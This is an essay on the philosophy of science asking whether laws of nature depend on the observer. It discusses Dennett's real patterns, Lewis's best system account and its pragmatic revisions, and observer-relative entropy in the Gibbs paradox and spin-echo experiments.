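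Many patterns can pass this test in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who sees bars with a lot of noise, and Brown, who has found a complicated regularity in part of what Jones calls noise. Both can get rich by betting on the next dot. Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones spends less effort on each bet.

More data would help Brown, at least if we compare total length. Suppose Jones's rule is wrong about 25 per cent of the dots and Brown's about 5 per cent, and Brown's rule takes 1,000 bits more to state. Listing the exceptions takes Jones about 730 bits per picture and Brown about 260. Jones's total is shorter for one picture, but Brown's is shorter by the third, and the gap keeps growing. Jones can still prefer the simpler rule because it is quicker to use, but that reason depends on Jones's resources.

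In Dennett's harder case, Jones and Brown predict what a woman called Ella will do from the beliefs and desires they attribute to her. Their predictions differ, sometimes on momentous matters. When they disagree, each is sometimes right, and neither can learn from those cases how to improve. Dennett concludes that there could be two different but equally real patterns in her behaviour, with no deeper fact that makes one of them correct.

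The two accounts may be equally real in Dennett's sense, but neither is necessarily the best available. If they score equally well in the long run and keep giving different odds, someone who averages their odds will eventually need fewer bits than either to record what Ella does, even after counting the bits needed to store both accounts. Dennett also accepts that enough physical detail, which Jones and Brown both treat as noise, would have predicted what she did. His argument is therefore good support for the claim that different minds could use different regularities, but much weaker support for the claim that they could have rival fundamental laws, because a fundamental law isn't supposed to leave out such detail.

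The gas in the cylinder fits Dennett's picture well. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, compares the particles to the individual dots and the gas laws to a pattern in them. The pattern is the same whether the gas is hydrogen or helium. But Boyle's law, that pressure is inversely proportional to volume at a fixed temperature, holds only approximately and only when the volume changes slowly. A few particles in a vast space do not behave like an ideal gas at all.

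McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, thinks Dennett's test admits too many patterns. His example is a map of sea level. Because the Earth spins, the sea is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles. Because the Earth's mass is uneven, it is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and weather add smaller differences, such as 20 centimetres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Oceanographers studying one of these patterns treat the rest as noise. McAllister points out that one can split any data into any pattern plus a remainder. He finds no objective place to draw a line, and concludes that all patterns are equally real.

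The counting argument suggests that real patterns can be distinguished from arbitrary ones. If someone subtracted a table of random numbers from the map of sea level and called the table a pattern, the remainder would be as irregular as the map, so the table and the remainder together would take more bits to record than the map alone. Almost all of McAllister's possible patterns are like this, and they fail Dennett's test in any ordinary language.

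McAllister also argues that by changing the other causes at work, one could make a bogus pattern compress a set of data better than a real one. This would happen only if the new causes put the bogus pattern into the data. But the argument does show that one cannot tell from a single set of data which cause produced which pattern. Ladyman answers that scientists look for the same thing in several independent kinds of measurement, as Perrin did with atoms. Temperature, for example, appears in many contexts besides the gas laws.

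### Why people want short laws

Not every compression teaches us something about the world. Queloz and Beckmann contrast Kepler, who reduced Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations to three laws, with a stenographer who shortens Brahe's catalogue by abbreviating its recurring words. The abbreviations would not help anyone predict where Venus will be next month, because they exploit regularities in the notation, whereas Kepler's laws exploit regularities in the motion of the planets. Queloz and Beckmann therefore disagree with Chaitin, who said that comprehension is compression. In their view, to understand something is to have a mental model of how its parts are connected. Such a model makes prediction possible, and we don't need to store what we can predict.

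They suggest that people look for a model that makes

L(D|M) + λL(M)

as small as possible, where λ (lambda) measures how much a person cares about keeping the model short. The need to predict would, by itself, favour ever more complicated models as long as they were more accurate. Queloz and Beckmann name three needs that push the other way. People have to hold a model in memory and work with it in their heads. They have to show others quickly that they know what they are talking about, so that others can decide whether to trust them. And they have to teach it.

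A compact description is not always convenient to use. Queloz and Beckmann point out that logicians can replace "and", "or" and "not" with a single symbol, ↑, where A↑B means that A and B are not both true. But "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and longer statements soon become unreadable. Having only one symbol is useful for studying the structure of logic, but it makes logic harder for nearly everyone who uses it.

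If this account is right, λ is one way physics depends on the observer. A solitary mind with an enormous memory would have nobody to convince or teach, and could be content with a huge, accurate model that it could not explain. Queloz and Beckmann call this "opaque understanding" and think large climate models already come close to it.

But λ multiplies only the length of the model, which is counted once, while the total penalty for the model's mistakes grows with every new observation. Whatever the value of λ, a model that keeps making avoidable mistakes will eventually score worse than a longer one that avoids them. Differences in λ can change which approximations a mind uses and how long it keeps them, but they cannot make an inaccurate law the best one forever.

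A preference for short models doesn't ensure that any accurate ones exist. Historians have as much reason as astronomers to want a few compact laws, because they also have to remember, persuade and teach. But their simplified accounts of how wars begin and empires fall predict far less than Kepler's laws do.

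## If laws are the best summary of the world, who decides what is best?

For those who think laws govern the world, a preference for short models, such as Queloz and Beckmann's λ, affects only which laws people find and use. It could matter much more to those who think a law is just part of the best summary of what happens, because then whatever determines how much brevity counts also helps determine what the laws are.

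### From Mill to Lewis

John Stuart Mill asked in 1843 which of the countless true generalisations about nature are laws. He answered that the laws are a small set from which the others follow. In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Dewar and Weatherall (2026) read him as leaving open why nature is regular at all. Frank Ramsey held a similar view in 1928, and in 1973 David Lewis turned it into a definition of a law, now known as the best system account.

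Lewis defines the laws by comparing systems, which are sets of true sentences that include everything that follows logically from them. A system is better if it is simpler, meaning that it has fewer and shorter axioms, and if it is stronger, meaning that it tells us more about the world. *Accept No Substitutes* (Sider 2025) describes the two extremes. "Everything is identical to itself" is very simple but uninformative, while a list of the value of every field at every point of space and time is complete but far too long. The laws are the generalisations in the system that best balances simplicity and strength.

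A generalisation therefore counts as a law because of what it contributes to a whole system. Suppose every book on a certain shelf is red. Adding this fact to Newton's laws would lengthen the system and tell us only about one shelf, so it remains an accident. The law of gravitation, by contrast, is one short statement that covers apples, moons and tides. Those who see laws as summaries like this account because it separates laws from accidents without assuming that the world contains anything beyond events.

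Lewis requires every sentence in the best system to be true, which is stricter than it looks. Bielińska (2026), in *Is the Best System Account of laws of nature really compatible with scientific practice?*, points out that no real gas obeys PV = nRT exactly, because the equation assumes molecules that have no size and exert no forces on one another between collisions. She concludes that the equation cannot belong to Lewis's best system, although engineers use it with great success. A follower of Lewis can reply that a nearby statement is true, for instance that thin gases obey the equation to within one per cent. But then the gas law enters the system only with a margin of error that an observer has to choose.

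Lewis imagined God giving humanity a "Concise Encyclopaedia of Unified Science", chosen by God's standards of truth and our standards of simplicity and strength. Our standards include how much weight to give simplicity against strength, and that weight can change which system is best. For example, system A might be 20 symbols long and leave out 100 facts, while system B is 60 symbols long and leaves out 10. If each symbol adds one point, each missing fact adds c points, and the lowest total wins, then A scores 20 + 100c and B scores 60 + 10c. When c is 0.2, A wins with 40 points against 62. When c is 1, B wins with 70 against 120. A wins whenever c is below 4/9, and B wins whenever it is above. Both systems are entirely true, and the facts do not determine the value of c.

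Like λ, the penalty matters less as the number of facts grows, but it could still determine which system is best when the systems' omissions do not grow with the size of the world. Lewis also measured strength differently, by how many possible worlds a system rules out, which requires a way to measure the size of a set of possible worlds.

### A theory one line long

Lewis noticed a worse problem in 1983. We could define a predicate, F, that applies only to things in worlds exactly like ours. The theory "everything is F" is true and takes one short line. It is also as strong as a theory can be, because it rules out every world that differs from ours in any way. It would therefore be the best summary however we weighed simplicity against strength. Every truth would then follow from the laws, so the breaking of a particular teacup would be as necessary as the conservation of energy.

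This trick is like the programming language in which the program "1" prints the whole record of a ball's flight. We can catch that trick by counting the length of the language as well as the program. But F's definition also has to be written in some language, and its length depends on which language we choose.

Lewis's remedy was to allow only words for perfectly natural properties, which mark real similarities between things whatever language anyone speaks. In *The Ideology of Pragmatic Humeanism*, Hildebrand classes having one unit of negative charge as perfectly natural, being green as somewhat natural, and a set containing only Lewis's beard, Hildebrand's essay and the number 7 as extremely unnatural.

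Philosophers' usual example of an unnatural property is "grue". In Hicks's version, from *A Practitioner's Guide to Pragmatic Humeanism*, the word covers green things that someone examines before 2050, together with blue things that nobody examines until after that year. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the emeralds that miners dig up in 2051 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. If Lewis is right, someone who thinks in terms of grue has a worse language than ours, even if they never find this out.

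Many philosophers who like the rest of the account reject this remedy. In *Laws and Natural Properties* (2007), Loewer is attracted to the account because it incorporates physicists' criteria, but he doubts that physicists' categories must match Lewis's natural ones. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender (2009) give the example of Murray Gell-Mann and others, who sorted particles called mesons and baryons into groups of eight and whose theory relied on a new property, fractional electric charge. Even if Gell-Mann had all the facts, reasoned perfectly and found the best possible summary in those terms, that summary might not be a law by Lewis's definition, because fractional charge may not be perfectly natural.

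Sider replies that physicists can follow the best methods and still be wrong, as anyone who believes in an independent world should accept. He also doubts that the example is coherent. If fractional charge has a short definition in natural terms, substituting that definition leaves the theory almost as simple, so the theory is a law after all. If the only definition is very complicated, "fractional charge" probably refers to nothing, like "phlogiston", and the theory was not true. Sider takes "natural property" to be a philosopher's name for the fundamental properties physicists already look for.

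Loewer prefers to let each system have its own vocabulary and to judge the two together as a package. Sider shows that this lets F back in. We can keep the equations of a respectable theory but reinterpret their symbols so that the equations are true only in our world. The reinterpreted theory is exactly as simple as the original and as strong as possible, so it counts as the better system.

One way to stop this is to judge a package by what it implies about the positions and motions of ordinary bodies, such as planets and projectiles. Loewer has suggested something similar. The package then also needs principles that connect its vocabulary with those bodies. Sider argues that if each package may choose these principles freely, even if they count against its simplicity, the laws will depend only on large-scale facts and on how many things exist, not on what the microscopic things are doing.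 He adds that people with radically different senses would have meant something else by "macroscopic". The laws would therefore still depend on the observer, through the choice of what a theory has to account for.

Cohen and Callender accept that laws are relative to a chosen set of properties, so economists can have their own laws without translating them into particle physics. But Sider points out that if any set is allowed, every truth is a law relative to some set, and nothing is a law relative to the empty set. Causes and claims about what would have happened depend on laws, so they become relative too. Even whether someone's hunger caused them to eat would depend on the chosen set. One could allow only sets that are useful to us, but usefulness seems to involve causes, so the definition would be circular.

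If Sider had to give up natural properties, he would define laws as the best summary of the facts about a list of properties: mass, charge, spin, distances in space and time, or whatever the right items are. This would stop anyone from changing the laws by changing their language, but he objects that nothing would explain why those properties are on the list.

### Ratbag idealism

Even with the language fixed, someone has to weigh simplicity against strength. Lewis worried that this left him open to a charge he called "ratbag idealism" ("ratbag" is a mild Australian insult). If the standards are facts about human psychology, changing human psychology would change the laws. A drug that made everyone care five times as much about missing facts would raise c from 0.2 to 1 and replace the laws of system A with those of system B, without directly affecting the stars or the atoms.

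*Ratbag Idealism* (Belot 2021) compares how reality depends on the mind for Lewis and for Kant. Belot defines a ratbag idealist as someone who thinks that an apparently fundamental aspect of the world, such as its laws, causes or geometry, depends on "human cognitive constitution". Kant fits this description because he held that space is a form of human perception. Lewis wanted to avoid ratbag idealism.

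Belot also discusses space aliens at length, and they make the problem harder to dismiss than the drug does. A species could have always set c at 1 and built its whole science on system B. Its members would call B's axioms laws as sincerely as we call A's axioms laws, without being wrong about any fact that either system covers.

Lewis once replied that when we ask what the laws would be if we thought differently, we apply the standards we actually have. By those standards, A would still be the best summary after everyone had taken the drug, so the drug would not change the laws. But the aliens can apply their own standards in the same way. In 1994 Lewis called his reply a "cosmetic remedy only" that made the problem harder to state without removing it.

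Sider explains the remaining problem by comparing "law" with "cool song". Suppose each subculture in Brooklyn uses the phrase for songs with the sounds it likes. Whether a song has those sounds doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But two groups can say "that is a cool song" about the same recording, and one can be right while the other is wrong. "Law" would be objective only if every reasonable standard picked out the same laws.

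Lewis accepted that some exchange rates might be psychological, but denied that everything was. He argued that a straight-line relationship is simpler than one involving fourth powers regardless of how we happen to think. He also hoped that one system would be so far ahead that reasonable differences wouldn't matter. Suppose a system C had 15 symbols and left out only 5 facts. It would beat both A and B at every exchange rate, so the aliens would choose it too.

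This reply works only if the world is a certain way, and no definition can guarantee that it is. A few equations cover so much of physics, which is some evidence that the world is that way, but people chose those equations by human standards. In 1983 Lewis thought that if several systems tied for best, the laws would be the generalisations they had in common, but by 1994 he thought that in that case there would be no laws.

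The hope also depends on ruling out unreasonable standards. Someone could devise a measure of simplicity that ranks a complete list of the facts highest. Sider excludes such measures because they are much less natural than the others, so anyone who rejects naturalness needs another reason to exclude them.

### The pragmatic turn

The philosopher Ned Hall argued in 2015 that the summarising camp should welcome the charge. If the difference between laws and other truths is not part of the world's basic structure, he saw no reason to keep "the details of our peculiar human situation" out of it. Friend (2022), in *The Humean pragmatic turn and the case for revisionary best systems accounts*, explains that this view helps Hall account for why physicists' preference for simple and informative theories seems to lead them to the laws. This is unsurprising if laws are by definition what scores best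 by such standards, but it needs explaining if laws are something else.

Hall's followers are called pragmatic Humeans because they hold that the best summary is the one most useful to agents with limited powers. Loew, Jaag and Hicks report in *Humeanism and the pragmatic turn* that, for Callender, Lewis's best summary is the one an ideal observer would choose, while the pragmatists' is the one an ideal adviser would recommend to a client with limited powers.

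Hall also argued that Lewis's own standards select the wrong system as best. His example is a "phony constant", a single number that records the position, mass and charge of every particle at one instant. For example, the positions of two particles at 0.35 and 0.82 can be combined by alternating their digits, which gives 0.3852. In a world with deterministic laws, the phony constant and the equations of motion imply everything that happens. Jaag and Loew, in *Making best systems best for us*, note that the laws would then allow only one history of the world. Physicists would be glad to know the number but would never call it a law.

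One objection is that the number is far too long to be simple. Hall answers that the real constants of physics also have endless digits. This answer is weaker if simplicity means a short description, because ten digits of a real constant are enough for very accurate predictions about many systems, whereas ten digits of the phony constant describe a few particles at most. Jaag and Loew think the example points to a deeper puzzle. If laws only summarise what happens, it is odd that physicists want them to allow a wide range of starting conditions that never occur, a feature called modal latitude. For example, we can use Newton's laws, but not Kepler's, to work out how the planets would have moved if they had started elsewhere.

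Jaag and Loew answer that "creatures like us" need laws to solve prediction problems. They mean all embodied agents with limited cognitive resources, including future humans and any alien scientists. Nobody knows the exact state of the whole world, so a usable law has to work in whatever situation a person might be in and give nearly correct answers to someone with nearly correct information. The phony constant does neither of these things.

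*The Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature* (Dorst 2018) also starts from why creatures like us want to discover laws. Dorst favours laws that predict well from information people can get in time to use it. He thinks locality and symmetry are among the features that make laws useful. Locality lets someone predict an event from what is nearby, and symmetry lets the same equation work in different places.

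Friend accepts Hall's general idea but not these additions to simplicity and strength. He asks whether laws have a feature because it is useful, or whether the feature is useful because the laws have it. Locality is useful to people in a world where distant events have little effect on nearby ones. If distant events had strong effects, agents might be sensitive to them and not need local laws. Friend concludes that the newer standards are by-products, and that simplicity and strength explain when laws will meet them.

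The older standards, simplicity and strength, also have difficulties. Hicks described a world where a drag force depends on speed through an infinite series of terms, each much smaller than the one before. No finite formula states the whole law, so by Lewis's definition it seems not to be a law, although scientists there could keep improving their predictions by adding terms. Friend thinks that a defender of the older standards can give a reasonable answer to such cases. One possible answer is that each truncated formula, with a stated margin of error, is true and belongs in the best summary because of the accuracy it adds.

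### An engineer with other laws

Hicks thinks that Hall makes laws depend too much on us. He imagines a bridge engineer who likes simple theories more than we do, or who accepts only discrete mathematics, which uses separate steps instead of continuous quantities, and so judges a bridge's safety by a different theory. Even if we call that theory's principles "schmlaws" and keep the word "laws" for our own, the engineer can justify schmlaws just as we justify laws, so we have no grounds to criticize the engineer if the bridge falls down.

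Hicks argues that real bridges can't settle which system is best, because laws and schmlaws are both true summaries of everything that ever happens and so have the same implications for every bridge that anyone builds. They can differ about bridges that nobody builds. If a court asks whether a collapsed bridge would have stood with a different design, the two systems may imply opposite answers, and whether the engineer is to blame depends on which one the court uses. In practice, two theories that both fit every real bridge would rarely differ about a slightly thicker cable, and the serious differences would concern designs unlike anything ever built.

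Hicks's solution is to derive the standards for laws from what any decision-maker must be like. His model agent is a version of what Hartle called an IGUS, an information gathering and utilising system. Its steps are easy to follow with an engineer who has to choose a beam for a footbridge:

1. The state of the world causes an internal representation of it. The engineer measures the gap and writes down 10 metres.
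2. The representation and the agent's goals generate a set of possible actions. The engineer considers a thin, a medium and a thick beam.
3. A part of the agent that Hicks labels LAWS predicts the outcome of each action. The engineer calculates that the beams will sag by 60, 20 and 8 millimetres under a crowd.
4. The agent ranks the outcomes and performs the action with the best one. The engineer can accept a sag of 25 millimetres and wants to save money, so the medium beam wins.
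5. The action has an actual outcome, which the agent observes. The beam sags by 24 millimetres.
6. The agent adjusts LAWS to reduce the difference between the prediction and the outcome. The engineer corrects the formula for the next bridge.

Hicks argues that anything without such a loop cannot offer a rival set of laws. An oyster opens or closes its shell in response to the water, but it does not compare imagined outcomes. A creature that compared imagined outcomes but never corrected them would not be making predictions. If evolution corrected them over many generations, each creature would have something like laws but could not choose between different standards for them.

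He draws several standards from the loop. Laws must allow many starting conditions, or the agent would have no options to compare. They must lead from one state of affairs to another. Some physical system, not necessarily a human brain, must be able to calculate a prediction from them in a finite time. Agents must be able to correct the laws by observation. The laws must also be informative about parts of the world, because no agent observes the whole. The statement "Everything is F" fails because it does not help anyone choose a beam.

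None of these standards depends on the agent's senses, culture or amount of memory. Hicks agrees with Friend that locality and symmetry may be useful only because of the laws our world happens to have, so he leaves them off the list.

He also tries to do without natural properties. He argues that every successful grue detector combines a colour detector with a clock, whereas a single device can detect green. Clocks and colour detectors come in so many kinds that a theory treating every combination as one simple thing would have difficulty meeting his standards. If aliens classify things differently, we can learn their categories and add them to ours, provided we can interact with them. If we can't, the world contains two unconnected sets of regularities, and scientific reasoning would fail in such a world anyway. This argument gives us good reason to expect that we could learn the aliens'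 vocabulary, but it doesn't show that they would choose the same axioms once both sides shared it.

Hicks's standards are conditions that any law must meet, and more than one set of laws can meet them. He accepts this, and thinks that every generalisation that meets them has some degree of necessity, including generalisations in economics. A and B then no longer compete, so no exchange rate is needed. But an engineer who uses only discrete mathematics can complete all six steps, so some schmlaws may also meet the standards. If they conflict with our laws about a bridge that nobody builds, the court still has to choose. Hicks is more successful at keeping human peculiarities out of the definition of a law than at showing that all agents would end up with the same laws.

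### Limits that presuppose laws

All these proposals appeal to what agents can and cannot do, and Hildebrand argues that this makes them circular. His example is his own limited ability at chess, which means that he would beat an absolute beginner and lose to a master, even if he never plays either. Similarly, a theory is useful to people only if they would do better with it than without it.

Those who see laws as summaries of the world usually explain claims about what would have happened by appeal to laws. Hildebrand's first smartphone never broke, but it would have broken if he had dropped it on concrete from a great height. To explain this, they follow Lewis and imagine a world as much like ours as possible in which the phone falls. That world must have the same laws as ours, or nearly the same, because otherwise the phone might bounce or float away. So laws determine what would happen,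 which determines what is useful, which is supposed to determine the laws.

A pragmatist could avoid the circularity by treating facts about what would happen as basic. But then there would be more to the world than the events in it, and the pragmatist would have to give up the summarising view.

Hicks's solution is that human needs explain why we chose the standards, but the standards themselves don't mention those needs. A building code can likewise require doors two metres high without mentioning people, although someone chose that height because of how tall people are. Hildebrand thinks this is the right strategy, but doubts that anyone has carried it out. In 2018 Hicks proposed four standards: breadth, strength, simplicity and modularity. Breadth is the range of systems the laws cover, and modularity is how far people can test the laws separately, as astronomers test gravity without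 considering electric forces.

These four criteria can conflict, so someone has to weigh them. If the definition fixes the weights, the best system in a messier world might be too complicated for any human to use. If the weights vary with what humans can manage, the definition again depends on human abilities.

Hicks's model agent avoids some of this, because its standards do not have to be traded off against one another. But in its first step the world causes a representation, and the summarising camp usually explains causation in terms of laws. Hicks admits that this may still be circular. The circularity threatens definitions of "law" in terms of usefulness, but not the more modest claim that our limits affect which laws we find, because the governing camp can say that the laws gave us those limits.

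### Lucy's experiment

Dewar and Weatherall object to the summarising view, whether or not it mentions agents. They argue that it cannot make sense of experiments, in which people create situations that may never have occurred before. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted placed a compass needle parallel to a wire, ran a current through the wire and found that the needle turned to lie across it. According to Ørsted, earlier experimenters had started with the needle across the wire and had seen nothing happen.

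In an example adapted from Michael Tooley, a world contains three kinds of particle, called rock, paper and scissor. Paper always destroys rock when they meet, and scissor always destroys paper, but rock and scissor have never met. An experimenter called Lucy prepares to bring them together, but the world ends just before she can. If laws only summarise what happens, and nothing else in that world bears on the question, there was no law about rock and scissor for Lucy to learn, even though she seems to have missed the chance to learn something.

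Lewis's theory of what would have happened gives an awkward result here. If it is a law that one particle always destroys the other, then one of them would have won. But the worlds in which rock wins are as similar to Lucy's as the worlds in which scissor wins, so it is false that rock would have won and false that scissor would have won.

Those who see laws as summaries can reply that real physics is more unified than this, so the best summary of the other collisions might already imply that rock beats scissor. Dewar and Weatherall answer that the experiment would then look like a waste of money, because the existing collisions would already have fixed the law. This answer is not convincing, because Lucy does not know about every collision and may have summarised badly the ones she does know about. She would learn from an unexpected result that her summary was wrong.

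They also consider what happens if Lucy succeeds, which makes the result of her experiment part of what the law summarises. They compare her knowledge to that of a craftsman who knows how a water clock works because he designed it, whereas scientists are supposed to discover facts that do not depend on their inquiries. But the craftsman's plan determines how the clock works, while Lucy only arranges the meeting and does not decide which particle survives.

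Their objection is more serious when applied to the next experiment. Lucy expects rock and scissor to behave the same way tomorrow and in other laboratories. If nothing makes them do so, her first result seems to give her no reason to expect it. A follower of Lewis can say that a world with lasting regularities has a much better summary than one without them, but Lucy can't learn from this which kind of world she lives in.

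### What governing laws explain

The governing camp holds that there is a fact about which particle would win, and that Lucy can find it out by experiment. Tim Maudlin holds that laws are basic features of the world that produce later states from earlier ones. Eddy Chen and Sheldon Goldstein agree that laws are basic, but think they constrain what can happen and do not need a fundamental direction of time. On both views, the same law applies in Lucy's laboratory and elsewhere, which explains why her result should hold in both places.

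Ratbag idealism does not threaten this view, because neither the drug nor the aliens' preference for system B would affect the laws. The governing camp can also allow for worlds with some patterns but no laws. Meyer (2025) objects in *Best Systems in Lawless Worlds* that Lewis's account implies that even these worlds have laws.

One drawback of the view that laws are more than summaries is that some facts about them may be impossible to discover. Two worlds could contain exactly the same events and end before rock ever met scissor, even though rock would have won under the laws of one and scissor under the laws of the other. No observation in either world could show which law held there. People who think laws are summaries see no difference between the two worlds.

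Wolfgang Schwarz raises a more general version of this difficulty, which Loew and colleagues summarise. Experiments directly show only what happens, not what must happen. If laws exist over and above events, every observation is compatible with many different sets of laws. The governing camp answers that we have reason to believe in a law because it explains the pattern in events. But a basic law requiring paper to destroy rock until 2050 and rock to destroy paper afterwards would explain all the collisions so far just as well as a simpler law. To expect the simpler law, the governing camp has to assume that basic laws tend to be simple or uniform.

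Lewis's camp has a similar problem, because any finite stretch of history could belong to many different overall patterns. But it can more easily explain why a preference for simple theories should lead to the laws, since it makes simplicity part of what a law is. For the governing camp, simplicity is only evidence of what the laws are, and the idea that laws govern does not explain why relying on simplicity has worked in our world so far.

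## Does disorder depend on who is looking?

Lewis's critics worried that human standards might affect the definition of a law, but in thermodynamics a human choice seems to affect the content of one. According to the second law, the entropy of an isolated system, loosely its disorder, practically never falls. This is why ice melts in a warm room and milk mixes into coffee but never separates again. But physicists calculate entropy by counting the detailed states that a coarse description treats as the same, and different observers can use different coarse descriptions. This makes the second law the strongest case for observer-dependence within accepted physics.

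### Counting microstates

The usual definition of entropy, which goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann, is

S = k ln W,

where W is the number of microstates that share a macrostate, ln is the natural logarithm, and k, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The logarithm makes entropies add. If one cylinder has W₁ possible microstates and another has W₂, the pair has W₁ × W₂, and the logarithm of a product is a sum.

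Suppose a partition confines a mole of gas to one half of a cylinder, and someone removes it. Each of the N molecules now has twice as much room, so the number of microstates W grows by a factor of 2ᴺ and the entropy grows by Nk ln 2. For one mole, Nk equals the gas constant R, 8.31 joules per kelvin, so the increase is about 5.8 joules per kelvin. The gas practically never gathers in one half again, because only a tiny fraction of the microstates now available to it have every molecule there. Even if two macrostates differ in entropy by a billionth of a joule per kelvin, the one with higher entropy has more microstates by a factor with over 30 trillion digits.

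Entropy depends on the choice of description through W, the number of microstates that look the same macroscopically. In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) accept that "looking macroscopically the same" has no unique precise definition, but argue that this matters less as the number of particles grows. Their argument holds for the precision of measurements. A mole of argon at room temperature has an entropy of about 155 joules per kelvin. Measuring its energy a thousand times more precisely would reduce W to roughly a thousandth of its value, but lower the entropy by only about 10⁻²² joules per kelvin. However, an observer who notices a new property of every molecule can change W by a factor as large as 2ᴺ, where N is the number of molecules, which changes the entropy by several joules per kelvin.

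### Two kinds of argon

Josiah Willard Gibbs noticed a puzzle about entropy in the 1870s. Suppose a partition separates a mole of one gas from a mole of a different gas, in equal volumes and at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, each gas spreads into twice its original volume and gains R ln 2 of entropy, so the total rises by 2R ln 2, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin. This increase is the same however similar the two gases are, provided they differ at all, but it drops to zero if they are the same gas. This sudden drop is known as the Gibbs paradox.

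Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, finds the solution in Gibbs's own early work. Undoing the mixing of two gases means restoring the properties that the observer tracks, not the microstate. If the gases are different, every molecule has to return to its original side, which requires a change somewhere else, such as lowering a weight. Putting the partition back is enough for two samples of the same gas, because nobody can tell which side a molecule came from.

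Jaynes then imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which behave identically in every experiment possible today. Physicists who mix a mole of A1 with a mole of A2 think they are mixing argon with argon, and they correctly predict the result by assigning no change of entropy. In the next century, someone discovers the element whifnium. A2 dissolves in it but A1 does not, so a whifnium piston lets only A2 through. A piston made of whafnium, another new element, does the reverse.

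With both pistons in place, the gases mix slowly, and each pushes against the piston that blocks it. A mole of gas that doubles its volume at a constant 300 kelvin does RT ln 2 of work, about 1.7 kilojoules, so the two gases together do about 3.5 kilojoules. That is enough to lift 350 kilograms by a metre. The energy comes from heat that flows in from the surroundings, whose entropy falls by 11.5 joules per kelvin. The two observers keep different accounts of the same events (in joules per kelvin):

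| What happens | Observer who cannot tell A1 from A2 | Observer who can |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes the partition, and the gases do no work | argon 0, surroundings 0, total 0 | argon +11.5, surroundings 0, total +11.5 |
| The gases mix through the pistons and do 3.5 kJ of work | argon 0, surroundings −11.5, total −11.5 | argon +11.5, surroundings −11.5, total 0 |

When someone simply removes the partition, every atom could follow the same path for both observers. The observers would still assign different entropy changes, and Jaynes holds that neither would be wrong. He concludes that entropy, unlike energy, is not a property of the microstate.

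The total of −11.5 appears to violate the second law. Jaynes compares the person with the pistons to a trickster, and adds that someone who knew of two varieties of A2 could trick the trickster. He therefore restates the law to say that nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating only the variables that define it, and that anyone who seems to see this happen should look for a variable they have missed. Evidence could still count against the law, because a missing variable has to show up in other ways, as A1 and A2 would if someone used the pistons to fill separate bottles with them.

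The story is less far-fetched than it sounds, because many elements turned out to be mixtures of isotopes, atoms that differ in mass but hardly at all in chemistry. Chemists can usually ignore the entropy of mixing isotopes, because ordinary reactions barely separate them and the same amount appears before and after. But chemists can't ignore whatever they like. *Information, order, complexity, and entropy in materials including biological systems* (2026) points out that two phases of a material must share the same zero of entropy, or the predicted temperature at which one changes into the other will disagree with experiment.

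Jaynes describes the 11.5 joules per kelvin as human information, and compares it to knowledge of how fish behave, which affects how many a person catches. But someone who knew all about A1 and A2 would get no work from mixing them without suitable pistons, and the pistons would move even if nobody understood why. Rovelli's *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?* (2015) makes this point with ordinary air. One entropy function describes air pushing on a single piston, and a different one describes air pushing on two pistons, one permeable to oxygen and the other to nitrogen. *Are Entropy Bounds Epistemic?* (2023) quotes the philosopher Wayne Myrvold, who treats entropy as relative to our means of both gathering information and manipulating systems.

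### Disorder that reverses itself

Nobody has found two kinds of argon like Jaynes's, but in 1950 Erwin Hahn performed a real experiment in which apparent disorder undid itself. He worked with atomic nuclei in a liquid, which behave like tiny magnets. The experiment has four stages:

1. The sample sits in a strong vertical magnetic field. A pulse of radio waves leaves the nuclei pointing in the same horizontal direction, and together they produce a measurable signal.
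2. Each nucleus turns about the vertical like the hand of a clock. The field is slightly uneven, so some turn faster than others. After a time τ they point every which way and the signal has vanished.
3. A second pulse flips the whole arrangement over like a pancake. The nuclei that were ahead are now behind by the same angle.
4. The nuclei keep turning at their old speeds, so the fast ones catch up. At time 2τ they line up again and the signal returns. This is the spin echo.

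An observer who describes the sample only by its total magnetism sees it go from perfect order to complete disorder and back. *Information in statistical physics* gives the entropy for N nuclei with two possible spin states each. The entropy calculated from the magnetism rises from zero to Nk ln 2 and then returns to zero, while the entropy calculated from the full description stays at zero. At time τ, each nucleus's direction still matches the local field strength, so the order survives in a form that the total magnetism does not show.

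In *The Spin-Echo Experiments and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (1998), Ridderbos and Redhead use the echo to argue against coarse-graining. A sample that is about to produce an echo has the same magnetism as one whose nuclei point at random, yet only the first responds to the second pulse. According to *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008), they call the echo "completely miraculous" from a coarse-grained point of view and conclude that the entropy never rose. But the fully detailed entropy of an isolated system never changes, so anyone who takes it to be the real entropy has to explain what else increases when milk mixes into coffee.

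The echo is easier to understand if we treat it like the argon. Experimenters who can apply the second pulse can do something other observers can't, so they need a description that includes the match between spin direction and field. *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes* (2010) constructs one by treating the spins' directions together with the molecules' motion, and finds that the entropy then never falls during an echo. Jeener (2023), in *More on the demons of thermodynamics*, also sees no violation of the second law in Hahn's own explanation.

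The experiment also shows that control can matter more than knowledge. The experimenter never learns which way any single nucleus points, because the pulse acts on all of them at once. But the echo is weaker if the experimenter waits longer before the second pulse, partly because molecules drift to places where the field is different, which the pulse cannot undo.

### Ice melts whatever anyone knows

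Some accounts go further than Jaynes's argon example requires and treat entropy as a measure of what an observer believes. In *Time and Chance*, Albert finds this absurd and asks whether anyone can seriously think our ignorance of the molecules helps make milk dissolve in coffee. Goldstein and colleagues also object, asking whether heat flowed from cold bodies to hot ones before there were people, or does so now in distant stars.

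They also give a case where an observer's beliefs give the wrong entropy. A sealed room contains a battery-powered heater, and an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is on. After ten minutes, the entropy of the room is higher if the heater was on than if it was off. The entropy calculated from the observer's beliefs is slightly above the average of the two values, so it is wrong either way. Jaynes can accept this, because the temperature of the room is one of his macroscopic variables whether or not anyone has read the thermometer.

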